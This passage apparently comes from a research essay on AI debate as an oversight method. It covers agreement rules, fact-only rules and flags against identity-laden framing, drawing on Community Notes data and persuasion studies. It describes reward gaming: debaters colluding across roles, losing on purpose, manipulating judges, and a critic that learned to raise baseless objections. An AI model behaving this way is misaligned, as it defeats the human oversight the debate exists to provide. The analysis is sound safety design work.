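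Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, analysed data from June 2026. Among 2.33 million notes with enough ratings to score, X had published 10.85%, but the rate varied widely by subject:

| Subject of note | Published |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
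| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

They sorted the notes by keyword, and most matched no subject, so these figures are approximate. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the rule. Wojcik and colleagues warned in 2022 that the rule might fail to surface good notes on contentious political topics, though they were seeing good notes on such topics at the time.

More recently, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, checked 189 posts spreading false claims about the 2026 US midterm elections. Only 13 carried a note, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Perhaps nobody had written a note for some of the others.

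Notes can also stay hidden because they have too few ratings. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found 88.5% of notes still waiting for more ratings, and some never receive the five they need to be eligible. Many unpublished notes presumably deserve to stay unpublished, but requiring agreement can count against good evidence. In *Request a Note* (2025), notes that cited higher-quality websites tended to have more polarized ratings, as did notes on political posts.

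Andreou and Sirivianos also found a divide that X's single viewpoint number doesn't capture. When they gave each rater and note a second number, the model predicted held-out ratings better, while a third added little. They interpret the first number as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second number and 11.7% of those that divided them most. Some of the most divisive notes may just be worse.

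A debate panel chosen by party could miss the same divide. In the mask debate, a liberal and a conservative who both distrust official laboratories might agree on the wrong answer, and the rule would accept it.

### The rule with two debate judges

The simplest version for AI debate uses one judge from each group. Suppose the conservative judge is right 40% of the time under Debater B's framing, which irritates the liberal judge, who is right 75% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both are right in 30% of debates (0.40 × 0.75) and both are wrong in 15% (0.60 × 0.25). The rule therefore accepts a verdict in 45% of debates, and 67% of those verdicts are correct.

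That is better than picking one of the two judges at random, which would give 57.5%, but worse than using the liberal alone. If the judges are right with probabilities a and b, the accuracy of accepted verdicts is

ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

If the first judge is right 50% of the time, the verdicts both judges agree on are only as accurate as the other judge's own, so her agreement adds nothing. If she is right less often than that, requiring her agreement makes the accepted verdicts less accurate. But the developer usually can't tell which judge the frame has misled.

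If both judges are right only 40% of the time, both are right in 16% of debates and both wrong in 36%, so only 31% of accepted verdicts are correct. This could happen if B appeals to both groups in the same debate. The rule accepts 52% of these debates, more than when B misled only one judge, so frequent agreement does not guarantee that the judges are right. Accepted verdicts are correct more than half the time only if the judges' accuracies, a and b, add up to more than 100%.

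The rule looks much better without framing. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, mainstream judges were right 71% of the time and skeptics 69%. If two such judges made mistakes independently, they would agree in 58% of debates and be right in 85% of those. Their real accuracy when they agree would probably be lower, since both groups are likely to struggle with the same hard claims.

Covering more divides makes the rule stricter. A developer worried about both party and trust in institutions might require four judges to agree, one for each combination. If each judge is independently right 65% of the time, accepted verdicts are 92% accurate, but the panel reaches a verdict in only 19% of debates.

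The discarded verdicts are unlikely to be a random sample. On X, a note about scams is about four times as likely to appear as one about immigration. If debates followed the same pattern, a developer who ran equal numbers on both subjects would get about four usable verdicts on scams for every one on immigration. The debaters would learn mainly from questions where appeals to identity have little effect. Running four times as many immigration debates would balance the numbers, but the usable verdicts would still come mostly from the immigration questions that divide people least.

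Withholding a verdict when opposed groups disagree is easier to defend if someone is using the debate to answer a question rather than to train a model. Telling her that the judges disagree is at least honest, and she can look for more evidence. But she will get this result most often on divisive questions, where she wanted protection from identity appeals.

### What debaters earn when the judges split

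In training, the developer also has to choose the debaters' reward when there is no verdict. If that reward is zero, the rule gives debaters the same incentives as averaging the judges' votes. With a vote for B counted as 1 and a vote for A as −1, the average is 1 if both judges pick B, −1 if both pick A, and 0 if they split. These are also B's rewards under the rule. In the simplest training methods, leaving out split debates has the same effect, because a reward of zero does not change the debaters.

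Other choices give different incentives. The table shows B's average reward for arguing the false answer, using the accuracies from the mixed-panel example. Each judge is 65% accurate without framing. With framing, a conservative who is swayed by it is 40% accurate, and a liberal who is repelled by it is 90% accurate.

| If the judges split | No framing | Frame sways conservative only | Frame also repels liberal |
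|---|---|---|---|
| Both debaters get 0 | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Both debaters get −1 | −0.76 | −0.58 | −0.88 |
| New pairs judge until one agrees | −0.55 | −0.11 | −0.71 |
| B wins by default | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.28 |

Making B the default winner is the worst choice, because B can then win by dividing the judges, even with a frame that repels some of them as strongly as it attracts others. Community Notes has a similar default. If raters don't agree on a note, the post stays uncorrected, which benefits the post's author.

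If both debaters lose when the judges split, B must persuade both groups to win, so it has a reason to avoid insulting either. But the game is no longer zero-sum, because the debaters' rewards add up to 0 if there is a verdict and −2 if there isn't. A model that plays both sides could therefore get more total reward by letting one side lose on purpose.

Calling in new judges after a split keeps the game zero-sum and still penalizes a debater for repelling the other group. In these examples, a debate needs about two pairs of judges. On a question where 5% of one group and 95% of the other are right, it would need more than ten, and the verdict would be right only half the time. B also gains more from a frame that the other group doesn't notice when new judges are called in (0.44) than when a split gives neither debater a reward (0.25).

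None of these payments removes that last incentive, so coded language remains a problem, as it does for a mixed panel.

AI systems can already write notes that pass this kind of test. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X published 18.0% of them, more than double the rate for notes written by people. This is mildly encouraging, since debaters under the rule would also need to write for both sides. But the AI accounts may have chosen easier subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that words like "scam" and "giveaway" were typical of published notes that appealed across the political divide, which suggests that a note's subject matters a good deal.

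### Judges who block agreement

Requiring agreement lets a small group easily block a verdict it dislikes. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that gained "helpful" status about three hours after its author proposed it. The account it corrected then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its channel on Telegram, a messaging app, to rate the note unhelpful. About a day later, the note had lost that status. The journalists found at least twenty similar appeals from that channel and one other.

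Raters can block notes without coordinating. In Truong and colleagues' simulations, the system broke down completely when about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful. X's code tries to exclude raters who often disagree with the eventual result, but by that point the bad raters had changed the result. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in real ratings: some published notes later disappear because of negative ratings from a small group whose viewpoint differs from that of the notes' earlier supporters.

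*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces part of this vulnerability to the scoring model, which gives every rater equal influence after accounting for viewpoint. The model also assumes that newcomers are neutral until they have rated enough notes. The paper's alternative gives more weight to raters whose ratings track a note's estimated quality. On widely rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy, and simulated attacks moved its scores much less. In a debate, though, this weighting could discount the one judge who notices a mistake the others miss.

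A developer who recruits and pays the judges doesn't have to worry about thousands of strangers joining in. But with only one judge per group, any judge can block a verdict. A conservative who knows the rule and dislikes the answer that seems to be winning the mask debate can vote for the other one, whatever she thinks of the evidence. The developer could keep the rule from judges and mix in questions that have known answers and a similar partisan pull. Judges who keep getting those wrong in their own party's favour are either blocking or badly biased, and the developer can replace them without working out which.

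## Confining debaters to the factual content of the question

A factual-content rule lets debaters argue only about facts that bear on the question, whereas mixed panels and agreement rules let them say anything and try to limit the damage when the judges vote. This rules out appeals such as "folks like us", and experiments on persuasion suggest that an honest debater can do well without them. But the rule doesn't stop debaters from presenting the permitted facts in a manipulative way. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test so far. AI debaters were told to stick to the facts of a detective story, and rhetorical techniques still shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested the rule against appeals to identity.

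### What the rule allows

A workable version of the rule lets a debater do three things:

1. State a fact that bears on the question.
2. Explain how the stated facts support an answer.
3. Challenge a fact or an inference in the opponent's argument.

A rule confining debaters to the factual content of the question bars everything else, including remarks about the judge, about which groups accept an answer, and about the character of people who disagree. Under a similar rule used by Liu and colleagues, debaters could interpret the evidence in competing ways but could not bring in outside evidence or invent facts.

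A fact bears on the question if learning it should change how likely a careful judge thinks each answer is. This is easy to apply to the particle counts in the mask debate, but harder to apply to Debater B's reply that a surgical-mask manufacturer paid for the test. Suppose an independent laboratory would report that cloth does worse 90% of the time if that is true and 10% of the time if it is false. A judge who starts at even odds should then be 90% sure after reading the report. Now suppose that a laboratory working for the manufacturer would report the same result 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. The judge should be only

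0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%

sure. The funding should lower her confidence by 15 points, so B should be able to mention it. B's further comment that big business has always lied to families like hers should not change her estimate at all.

Here is how the rule might apply to statements in the mask debate:

| Statement | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More particles came through the cloth masks | Allowed | It measures what the question asks about |
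| Household cotton lacks a layer of filtering fibres | Allowed | It explains the result |
| The laboratory taped both masks flat over a pipe | Allowed | It limits what the test can show |
| Folks like us never needed a bureaucrat to tell us what to do | Barred | It is about the judge's group |
| The experts were counting on you not to check | Barred | Even if true, it has no effect on how cotton filters |
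| A surgical-mask manufacturer paid for the test | Disputed | It affects how far to trust the result, but may also sway judges who dislike big business |
| The experts have never had to fit a mask on a wriggling child | Disputed | It might affect what they know about fit, but it also flatters parents |

One way to settle the disputed cases is to ask whether the statement would be equally relevant to a judge from the opposing group. The manufacturer's payment would be equally relevant, but the remark about the wriggling child probably wouldn't be, unless B can show that the experts' inexperience led to a particular mistake.

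What the rule excludes also depends heavily on how the question is worded. "Do cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks?" could be about the material or about the mask as worn. Gaps at the cheeks may decide the debate if the question is about worn masks, but if it is about the material, they are irrelevant and the rule bars B's best argument. The developer therefore has to settle such ambiguities before the debate starts, or let the debaters argue about what the question means.

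### Enforcing the rule

The simplest way to enforce the rule is to put it in the debaters' prompt, as Liu and colleagues did. They also gave each debater a detailed plan that alternated between sentences stating facts and sentences explaining what they showed, which makes it easier to see where a debater has gone beyond the evidence. But training can override a prompt, as it did with the supposedly honest critic in the mathematics experiments.

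Software can check some facts. In an early example, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. When a debater quoted the story, a program looked for the same words in the text and marked the quotation as verified or unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debate, compared with 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. These figures don't show how much the quotation check contributed, because it was only one part of the setup.

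A quotation check can catch an invented sentence, but it can't catch selective quotation. B could accurately quote one sentence from a laboratory report and leave out the next, which reverses its meaning. A verified quotation can also contain an appeal to the judge's identity. If a newspaper columnist wrote that "ordinary families knew better than the experts", B could quote the column word for word, and the program would mark the appeal as verified. The check therefore has to be limited to sources of evidence, such as the laboratory's report, or combined with a check for relevance.

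A referee could do that second check by striking barred passages before the judge sees them. Unlike a neutral rewriter, the referee adds no wording, so the judge reads only what the debaters wrote. If a struck passage also contained a relevant fact, the debater can resubmit the fact without the barred appeal.

Striking a passage removes its benefit but doesn't punish the debater for trying, so the developer may want to add a penalty. The right size depends on how well the referee can tell framing from evidence. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and that the funding claim would raise B's chance of winning by 8 percentage points. That is worth 0.16 to B. If the referee wrongly strikes the claim 30% of the time, B gains from making it only if the penalty c satisfies

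0.7 × 0.16 > 0.3c

which means that c must be below about 0.37. An obvious identity appeal that raises B's chance by 9 points is worth 0.18. If the referee catches it 80% of the time, any penalty above 0.045 makes it unprofitable. So there is plenty of room for a penalty that deters the appeal without deterring the evidence. But if B learns a coded phrase that works just as well and the referee catches it only 30% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 0.42. At that level B will also stop mentioning the funding. The rule then costs the judge useful information even in debates where the referee strikes nothing.

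Courts face a similar choice. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets US courts exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, among other things, substantially outweighs its value as proof. The word "substantially" favours letting evidence in. A debate referee who followed the same principle would keep the funding claim and strike only the language about big business. In a written debate, the referee can also hold the text back until the check is complete, whereas a trial judge can often only tell jurors to disregard something they have already heard.

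Liu and colleagues borrow a different idea from the courts. They cite Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, who wrote about how judges fall back on intuition and proposed checklists and structured consideration of several factors. In AI debate, the judge might have to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before choosing a winner. According to Liu and colleagues, such measures have made decisions more consistent between judges. But a checklist might not make decisions more accurate if every judge has the same blind spot.

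### How human debaters got round OpenAI's rules

Rules that look sufficient can fail quickly once someone has a reason to get around them. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe experiments with human debaters at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The other defended a worse answer using whatever tactics worked. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, and they revised the rules whenever dishonest debaters found a way to win.

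At first, the debaters took turns writing short statements in any form they liked. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or asked new ones to change the subject. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

The researchers then made the debaters choose one disputed claim and spend the next round on it alone. They repeated this until the dispute was narrow enough to judge, and the winner of the last round won the debate. Dishonest debaters responded by making claims with more than one meaning.

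In one debate, a debater argued that air escapes from a melting iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't imply a spill. If the phrase includes the air, an increase would imply a spill, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning defended the step under attack. B could do something similar in the mask debate by claiming that cloth masks "protect" as well as surgical ones, then saying that "protect" referred to fit whenever A brought up filtering.

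The next revision added cross-examination, which works in three steps:

1. A debater picks an earlier statement by the opponent and asks what it meant.
2. A copy of the opponent from the moment of that statement answers, without knowing how the debate has gone since.
3. The debater can show the answer to the judge.

If the copies always answer the same way, the honest debater knows which part of the argument is false and attacks that part. If they contradict each other, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. In the idealized theory, this extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that is at least as large and probably larger. AI models are easy to copy, but the researchers had to imitate the copies by having human debaters replay earlier rounds.

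Cross-examination seemed promising in several examples, but it exposed another problem. A dishonest debater could present an argument so long or confusing that neither side could find the mistake, and under the rules, an argument with no identified flaw counted as correct. The researchers had not solved this problem when they wrote up the work.

The researchers also found that dishonest debaters often split a problem up in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who only attacked those claims tended to do badly. The researchers therefore had both sides present their own cases at the same time, then let each attack the other's. A developer who adopts a factual-content rule should probably do the same, since a referee who checks one sentence at a time would find nothing to strike in a misleading argument made of true claims.

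These trials were informal and meant to find problems quickly, and Barnes and colleagues give no success rates for the different rules. People's views on physics puzzles also don't split along group lines. But a handful of people found all of these tactics without any training runs, and an AI debater that trains on thousands of debates will have many more chances to find them.

### Manipulation with the facts held fixed

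Liu and colleagues measured how much rhetoric can achieve when the facts stay the same. They had two AI debaters argue about who was guilty in each of four short detective stories with known culprits. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had found most suspicious. Each debater retold the story using facts that favoured its accusation, argued for that accusation, and then replied to the other. The judges never saw the original story.

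Each story had one plain debate. The researchers then created versions in which one debater used one of four techniques:

- *Anchoring* treats an early fact as the standard against which the judge should weigh everything else.
- *Jargon* gives ordinary facts technical or legal-sounding names.
- *Fallacies* are errors of reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument.
- *Verbosity* makes the argument longer.

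They applied each technique to each side, in two variants, and left the opponent's statements unchanged. With the plain debates, this gave

4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

After exclusions, 369 people each judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by identifying the debater who accused the culprit. The researchers preregistered their main hypothesis.

The side that spoke first won 66.9% of the time when it used a technique and 49.7% when its opponent did. Half the difference is 8.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 (p = 0.002). This is the same calculation as for the framing effect F, but with these four techniques in place of identity-laden framing. The estimates for the separate techniques are much less certain:

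| Technique | Shift towards the side using it | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |

None of the four estimates is statistically significant alone, which is unsurprising with about 75 judges for each. They are also too close together to show that any technique works better than another.

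As in the mask example, the effect doesn't show up in average accuracy. Judges were right 51% of the time in the plain debates and 52% of the time when one debater used a technique. Based on the published figures, they were right about 60% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit used a technique and about 43% of the time when the other debater did. A debater arguing for the wrong answer could therefore use these techniques to make the judge less accurate than a coin toss without breaking the rule against outside or invented evidence.

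The 8.6-point figure may be too high because the researchers filtered the manipulated debates before recruiting anyone. They showed each debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched to the side using the technique and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. A debater that used the same techniques without this filter would probably gain less. However, training also selects whatever wins, and from far more versions, so the figure may not be too high for a trained debater.

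The verbose arguments also included an additional reason from the story, with supporting facts, so judges who preferred them may have been responding to the extra evidence. Leaving verbosity out makes little difference, since the other three techniques average about 8 points.

Oddly, the side speaking first won 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more than when it used a technique. If these figures are accurate, the techniques did not help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's win rate by about 21 points. But only 72 people judged the plain debates, so the margin of error is more than 10 points either way. The experiment was too small to show whether the techniques help both speakers equally.

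The study also can't show how much the fact rule helped, because every debate used it. If debaters had been free to invent evidence, they might have shifted verdicts by 20 points, which would mean the rule prevented more than half of the damage, or by 9, which would mean it did almost nothing. The results show only that the rule is insufficient. Measuring its effect would require running the same debates with and without it.

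None of the techniques appealed to the judge's group. The closest was one of the seven fallacies, the "genetic fallacy", which means judging a claim by its origin instead of its merits. In the mask debate, B might say that a government laboratory ran the test and that this alone discredits the result. A factual-content rule should let B name the laboratory, and it is then hard to stop B from exaggerating what the name implies. Liu and colleagues don't report a separate result for this fallacy.

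One judge brought identity into the decision without prompting from the debaters. Explaining a verdict on a story about a stolen briefcase, the judge said there was too little evidence against either porter and added, "I am a more reserved person, so I can identify with porter 3's demeanor". The judge admitted to being biased, and the verdict was wrong. The porter's manner was part of the story, so a debater could mention it without breaking the rule.

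### Whether facts are enough to persuade

A factual-content rule would do more harm than good if an honest debater needed emotional or personal appeals to change a judge's mind. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested a similar question by changing one feature at a time in AI conversations about conspiracy theories. In their first experiment, 1,290 US adults each described a theory they believed, and GPT-4 then argued against it in a conversation with them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

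Belief fell by 10.9 points in the standard conversation. It fell by 11.6 points when the prompt told GPT-4 to inform people instead of persuading them, the version most like a factual-content rule. When the prompt told it to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. This last result doesn't show how much facts and reasoning each contributed, but that matters little here because the rule lets debaters use both.

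The difference between the standard and informing versions was close to zero, with a plausible range from about 4 points in favour of the standard version to 5 points in favour of the informing version. GPT-4 may therefore have lost some of its persuasiveness when used to inform rather than persuade, though probably less than half of it.

A second experiment, with 903 adults and the newer GPT-5.2, is more relevant to identity. The researchers asked participants how many of the people close to them shared their belief in the conspiracy theory. If people protect beliefs that tie them to their group, those surrounded by fellow believers should be hard to persuade. In the quarter of the sample whose friends and relatives agreed with them most, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, compared with about 13 points for the whole sample.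 The smaller effect might reflect some resistance, but the researchers found no clear tendency for the effect to shrink as more friends and relatives agreed. Friends who share a conspiracy theory are also not quite the same as a political or religious group.

These results are encouraging for an honest debater, but the AI in the experiments had no opponent and was arguing against theories that the evidence mostly contradicts. In a debate, the dishonest side can use facts too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which AI models argued for assigned positions in conversations with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the models' instructions, including which of eight persuasion strategies to use.

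Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own moral values, did significantly worse than the basic prompt. Giving models information about the individual added only 0.4 points on average. Salvi and colleagues' much smaller study suggested a 10-point gain from knowing the audience, although the two studies used different measures.

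Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that facts are more persuasive than moral appeals. If that carried over to debate, identity appeals would be a weak strategy and debaters would lose almost nothing by following the rule. But the experiment compared conversations built around moral appeals with conversations built around facts, so it doesn't show what happens when a debater combines the two, for example by putting "folks like us" in front of the same evidence.

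The findings on accuracy are less reassuring for a rule that encourages debaters to use more facts. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other prompts, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A listener would hear nine or ten false claims per conversation with the facts-and-evidence prompt and about two with the others. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell similarly, from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

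False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. Persuasiveness rose with the total number of claims, and accuracy tended to fall as the models made more of them. A debate judge faces much the same problem whether or not the falsehoods themselves persuade, because an opponent can't refute ten false claims in a short reply, and any left unanswered may count in favour of the debater who made them.

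A factual-content rule should therefore limit the number of claims and include some way to check them. Costello and colleagues' results suggest that an honest debater could cope with such a limit. When they told GPT-4 to keep its replies short, it used about half as many words and a third fewer claims. Belief still fell by 13.8 points, with no sign that the short replies were less persuasive than the standard version. The mathematics experiments and Liu and colleagues' verbose debates both suggest that long arguments can sway a judge, and a limit would also reduce that advantage.

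### What the rule costs

Even a short list of accurate, relevant facts can mislead. In one of Liu and colleagues' stories, a guest steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom during a party. The best clue against her is the marks her high heels leave in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets, and his accuser could truthfully point out that he had somewhere to hide a necklace. Of the judges who explained their verdict, 34 relied mainly on physical evidence such as the heel marks, and 29 of them were right. Another 13 relied mainly on who had the opportunity, with many focused on the pockets, and only two of the 13 were right.

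The usual remedy is for the opponent to point out the heel marks. That works when both sides have the same evidence, as they did here. In the mask debate, A may not know that the study B relies on had ten participants, or that three larger ones found the opposite. The developer could give both debaters the same sources and require each to list the best evidence against its own answer. A debater would then find it harder to hide an inconvenient study, though it could still list the least damaging evidence.

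Paying attention to facts doesn't protect judges from rhetoric. In the manipulated debates, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence sided with the debater using the technique 69% of the time, slightly more often than judges who gave other reasons. Across all four stories, judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But most of them had read the two stories that people found easier, so this gap doesn't show that telling judges to concentrate on physical evidence would help.

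The rule's most serious drawback is that debaters can't argue about what people should do. Neutral rewriting may narrow a debate about masks in schools to what a laboratory can measure. A factual-content rule does so by design, because how much it matters that children can see faces is not a factual question.

One solution is to have the debaters argue only about how many infections masks prevent and how much they hinder learning, while somebody else decides how much each matters. This suits a government department that has to set a policy and can take responsibility for the value judgments. It is less suitable for training an AI system to give advice, because the system would not learn from the debate how to weigh one consideration against another.

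The developer could also let debaters state values in conditional form, such as "if preventing infections matters more than seeing faces, schools should have required masks". The debater can then argue about whether the conclusion follows without telling the judge what people like her believe. This keeps more of the argument, but the debater can still appeal to each judge's group without breaking the rule, by choosing "if parents' freedom matters most" for one judge and "if protecting the vulnerable matters most" for another. The developer could reduce this risk by fixing the list of values before the debate and making both sides address all of them.

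## Rewarding debaters for flagging an opponent's framing

A framing flag is a debater's formal claim that its opponent has used identity-laden framing, and the debater earns a reward if an arbiter agrees. Without flags, a referee who enforces a factual-content rule has to spot disguised appeals unaided, while a debater in training gets thousands of chances to get one past the referee. Flags give the task of spotting appeals to the other debater, which loses votes whenever an appeal works and is probably about as good at recognising appeals as its opponent is at writing them. However, debaters may flag innocent passages too. Experiments with AI critics that look for mistakes in another model's work suggest that they will, unless false accusations are penalised.

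### How a flag works

A flag could go through five steps.

1. The debater quotes the passage word for word.
2. It names the group that the passage appeals to and explains how.
3. It restates the passage's claim without the appeal, or says that no claim is left.
4. An arbiter, who doesn't vote on the debate, upholds or rejects the flag.
5. The judge reads the restatement if the arbiter upheld the flag, and the original passage otherwise.

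In the mask debate, Debater B argued that the experts had taped both masks flat over a pipe because they had never had to fit a mask on a child. Debater A might flag this as follows:

> My opponent writes, "they have never had to fit a mask on a wriggling child the way our families have". This appeals to parents by contrasting their families with the experts. Without the appeal, the claim is that the laboratory taped both masks flat over a pipe, so no air could leak round the edges.

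The tape is B's best point, so A has a good reason to leave it out of the restatement. A neutral rewriter might drop it by accident, but A, as B's opponent, gains from every omission. The arbiter should therefore reject any flag whose restatement loses relevant content, even if the quoted words really are an appeal to the judge's identity. Software can check that the quotation is accurate, while B can point out anything missing from the restatement.

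Flags have an advantage over a fixed rewriter or referee because debaters can adapt. If B discovers a coded phrase that wins votes, A starts losing debates because of it, so A has a reason to learn to recognise it.

### When flagging pays

Suppose an upheld flag earns 1 point and a rejected one costs 3. If the arbiter upholds the flag with probability p, flagging pays on average when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0

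which means that p must exceed 75%. More generally, if an upheld flag earns r and a rejected one costs c, p must exceed c / (r + c).

The next table assumes that an upheld flag earns 1 point, and that the arbiter upholds 80% of flags against real appeals and 30% of flags against innocent passages.

| Cost of a rejected flag | Chance of success needed | Average return, real appeal | Average return, innocent passage |
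|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 0% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 1 | Above 50% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 3 | Above 75% | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| 9 | Above 90% | −1.0 | −6.0 |

If false flags carry no penalty, A's best strategy is to flag everything B writes. In a debate with ten innocent passages, A would on average get three of them replaced and earn 3 points. Training wouldn't correct this even after B had stopped appealing to identity, because A would still earn points from the arbiter's mistakes.

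A penalty of 9 is too high because even well-founded flags lose points. A penalty of 3 works for obvious appeals but probably not for coded ones. If the arbiter recognises a coded phrase only half the time, flagging it loses 1 point on average, so A won't flag it. The developer would have to measure how accurate the arbiter is and adjust the penalty as the debaters' wording changes.

A successful flag also helps A win the debate, which lowers the threshold. With a win again scoring 1 and a loss −1, removing an appeal that gains B 9 percentage points is worth 0.18 to A. With stakes of 1 and 3, this only lowers the threshold from 75% to 72%. But one upheld flag is then worth half the difference between winning and losing, and the debaters may concentrate on flags and neglect the question. Suppose the developer shrinks the stakes to 0.05 and 0.15 to avoid this. Flagging then pays whenever p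 exceeds

0.15 / (0.05 + 0.18 + 0.15) ≈ 39%

To get back to 75%, the penalty would have to be 0.69, more than thirteen times the reward.

The developer also has to decide where the reward for an upheld flag comes from and where the penalty for a rejected one goes. If the reward isn't deducted from the other debater's score, a model that plays both sides can collect it by writing an obvious appeal in one role and flagging it in the other. Deducting it from the debater who wrote the appeal prevents this and also discourages such appeals. The penalty for a rejected flag should not be added to the opponent's score, though, or the opponent could gain by writing innocent sentences that look like appeals and waiting for them to be flagged.

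### Punishing every warning

A developer worried about false alarms could make the opposite mistake and punish all warnings, even justified ones. An extreme case, discussed in an online exchange about debate, is a losing debater who tells the judge that its opponent is taking control of her mind and that she must stop reading at once. If the claim might be true, she can't safely read the opponent's reply.

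One suggestion was that when a debater raises the alarm, the judge should stop reading and give that debater only a 25% chance of winning, decided by coin flips. A false alarm then helps only a debater who expects to win less than a quarter of the time. But a debater who manipulates the judge still wins 75% of the time when its opponent raises the alarm. An honest debater with an even chance of winning would do better to keep quiet, and both sides might race to manipulate the judge first.

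The revised suggestion would require the accuser to explain what is wrong with the opponent's statements while the judge keeps reading both sides. This assumes that exposing manipulation is easier than carrying it out. That often seems reasonable for identity appeals, since a judge can read "folks like us" and still follow an argument about particle counts. Penalising only the flags that an arbiter rejects preserves the incentive to report real appeals.

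### Why the judge should not rule on flags

A flag can also appeal to identity. Debater A might write, "My opponent is pandering to people like you and assumes you won't notice." This tells the judge that debater B looks down on her group, and it may sway her as much as anything B wrote. If the judge rules on flags, the accusation has already affected her by the time she rejects it. Debater A can make the accusation even if B has said nothing about any group.

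The arbiter should therefore work separately from the judge, who should see only the resulting text. If she learned that the arbiter had upheld a flag against B, she could turn against B's whole case, even though a debater arguing for the true answer can also use framing.

An arbiter also has political leanings, which the developer could test for with matched pairs of passages, as with a neutral rewriter. If the developer uses an arbiter from each group, it faces a harder choice between requiring both to agree before upholding a flag and accepting either one's ruling. Suppose each arbiter wrongly upholds 30% of false flags, independently of the other. Requiring agreement would uphold 9% of false flags, while accepting either ruling would uphold 51%. But suppose an arbiter from the target group recognises a coded phrase 60% of the time and an outsider recognises it 20% of the time, again independently.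 Requiring agreement would then catch the phrase in only 12% of cases, compared with 68% if either ruling is enough. The developer would need better arbiters to reject most false flags and still catch most coded language.

### How AI critics behave when objections are free

In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critic faced no extra penalty for attacking a correct solution. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did.

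The trained critic relied on two kinds of objection. Some pointed out steps the solution had skipped or failed to justify, while others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes, but they occasionally won a few, which was enough to earn some reward. If there were no penalty for flagging an opponent's framing, a debater would probably learn to do something similar, such as flagging the word "families" in any sentence about children's masks.

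Even so, the critic did more good than harm, since the solver's accuracy peaked higher with it than without it. Some false flags may therefore be tolerable if flagging keeps debaters from gaining by real appeals. But the comparison makes flagging look more reliable than it is, because a judge can rework a step in a calculation, while an arbiter has no equally reliable way to check whether a phrase is an appeal.

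Kenton and colleagues also found that recognising an error is easier than persuading a judge of it. They used the known answers to train a critic, which learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. A debater might likewise recognise coded language but be unable to convince the arbiter, and with a penalty of 3 it would then stay silent.

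### False objections from untrained critics

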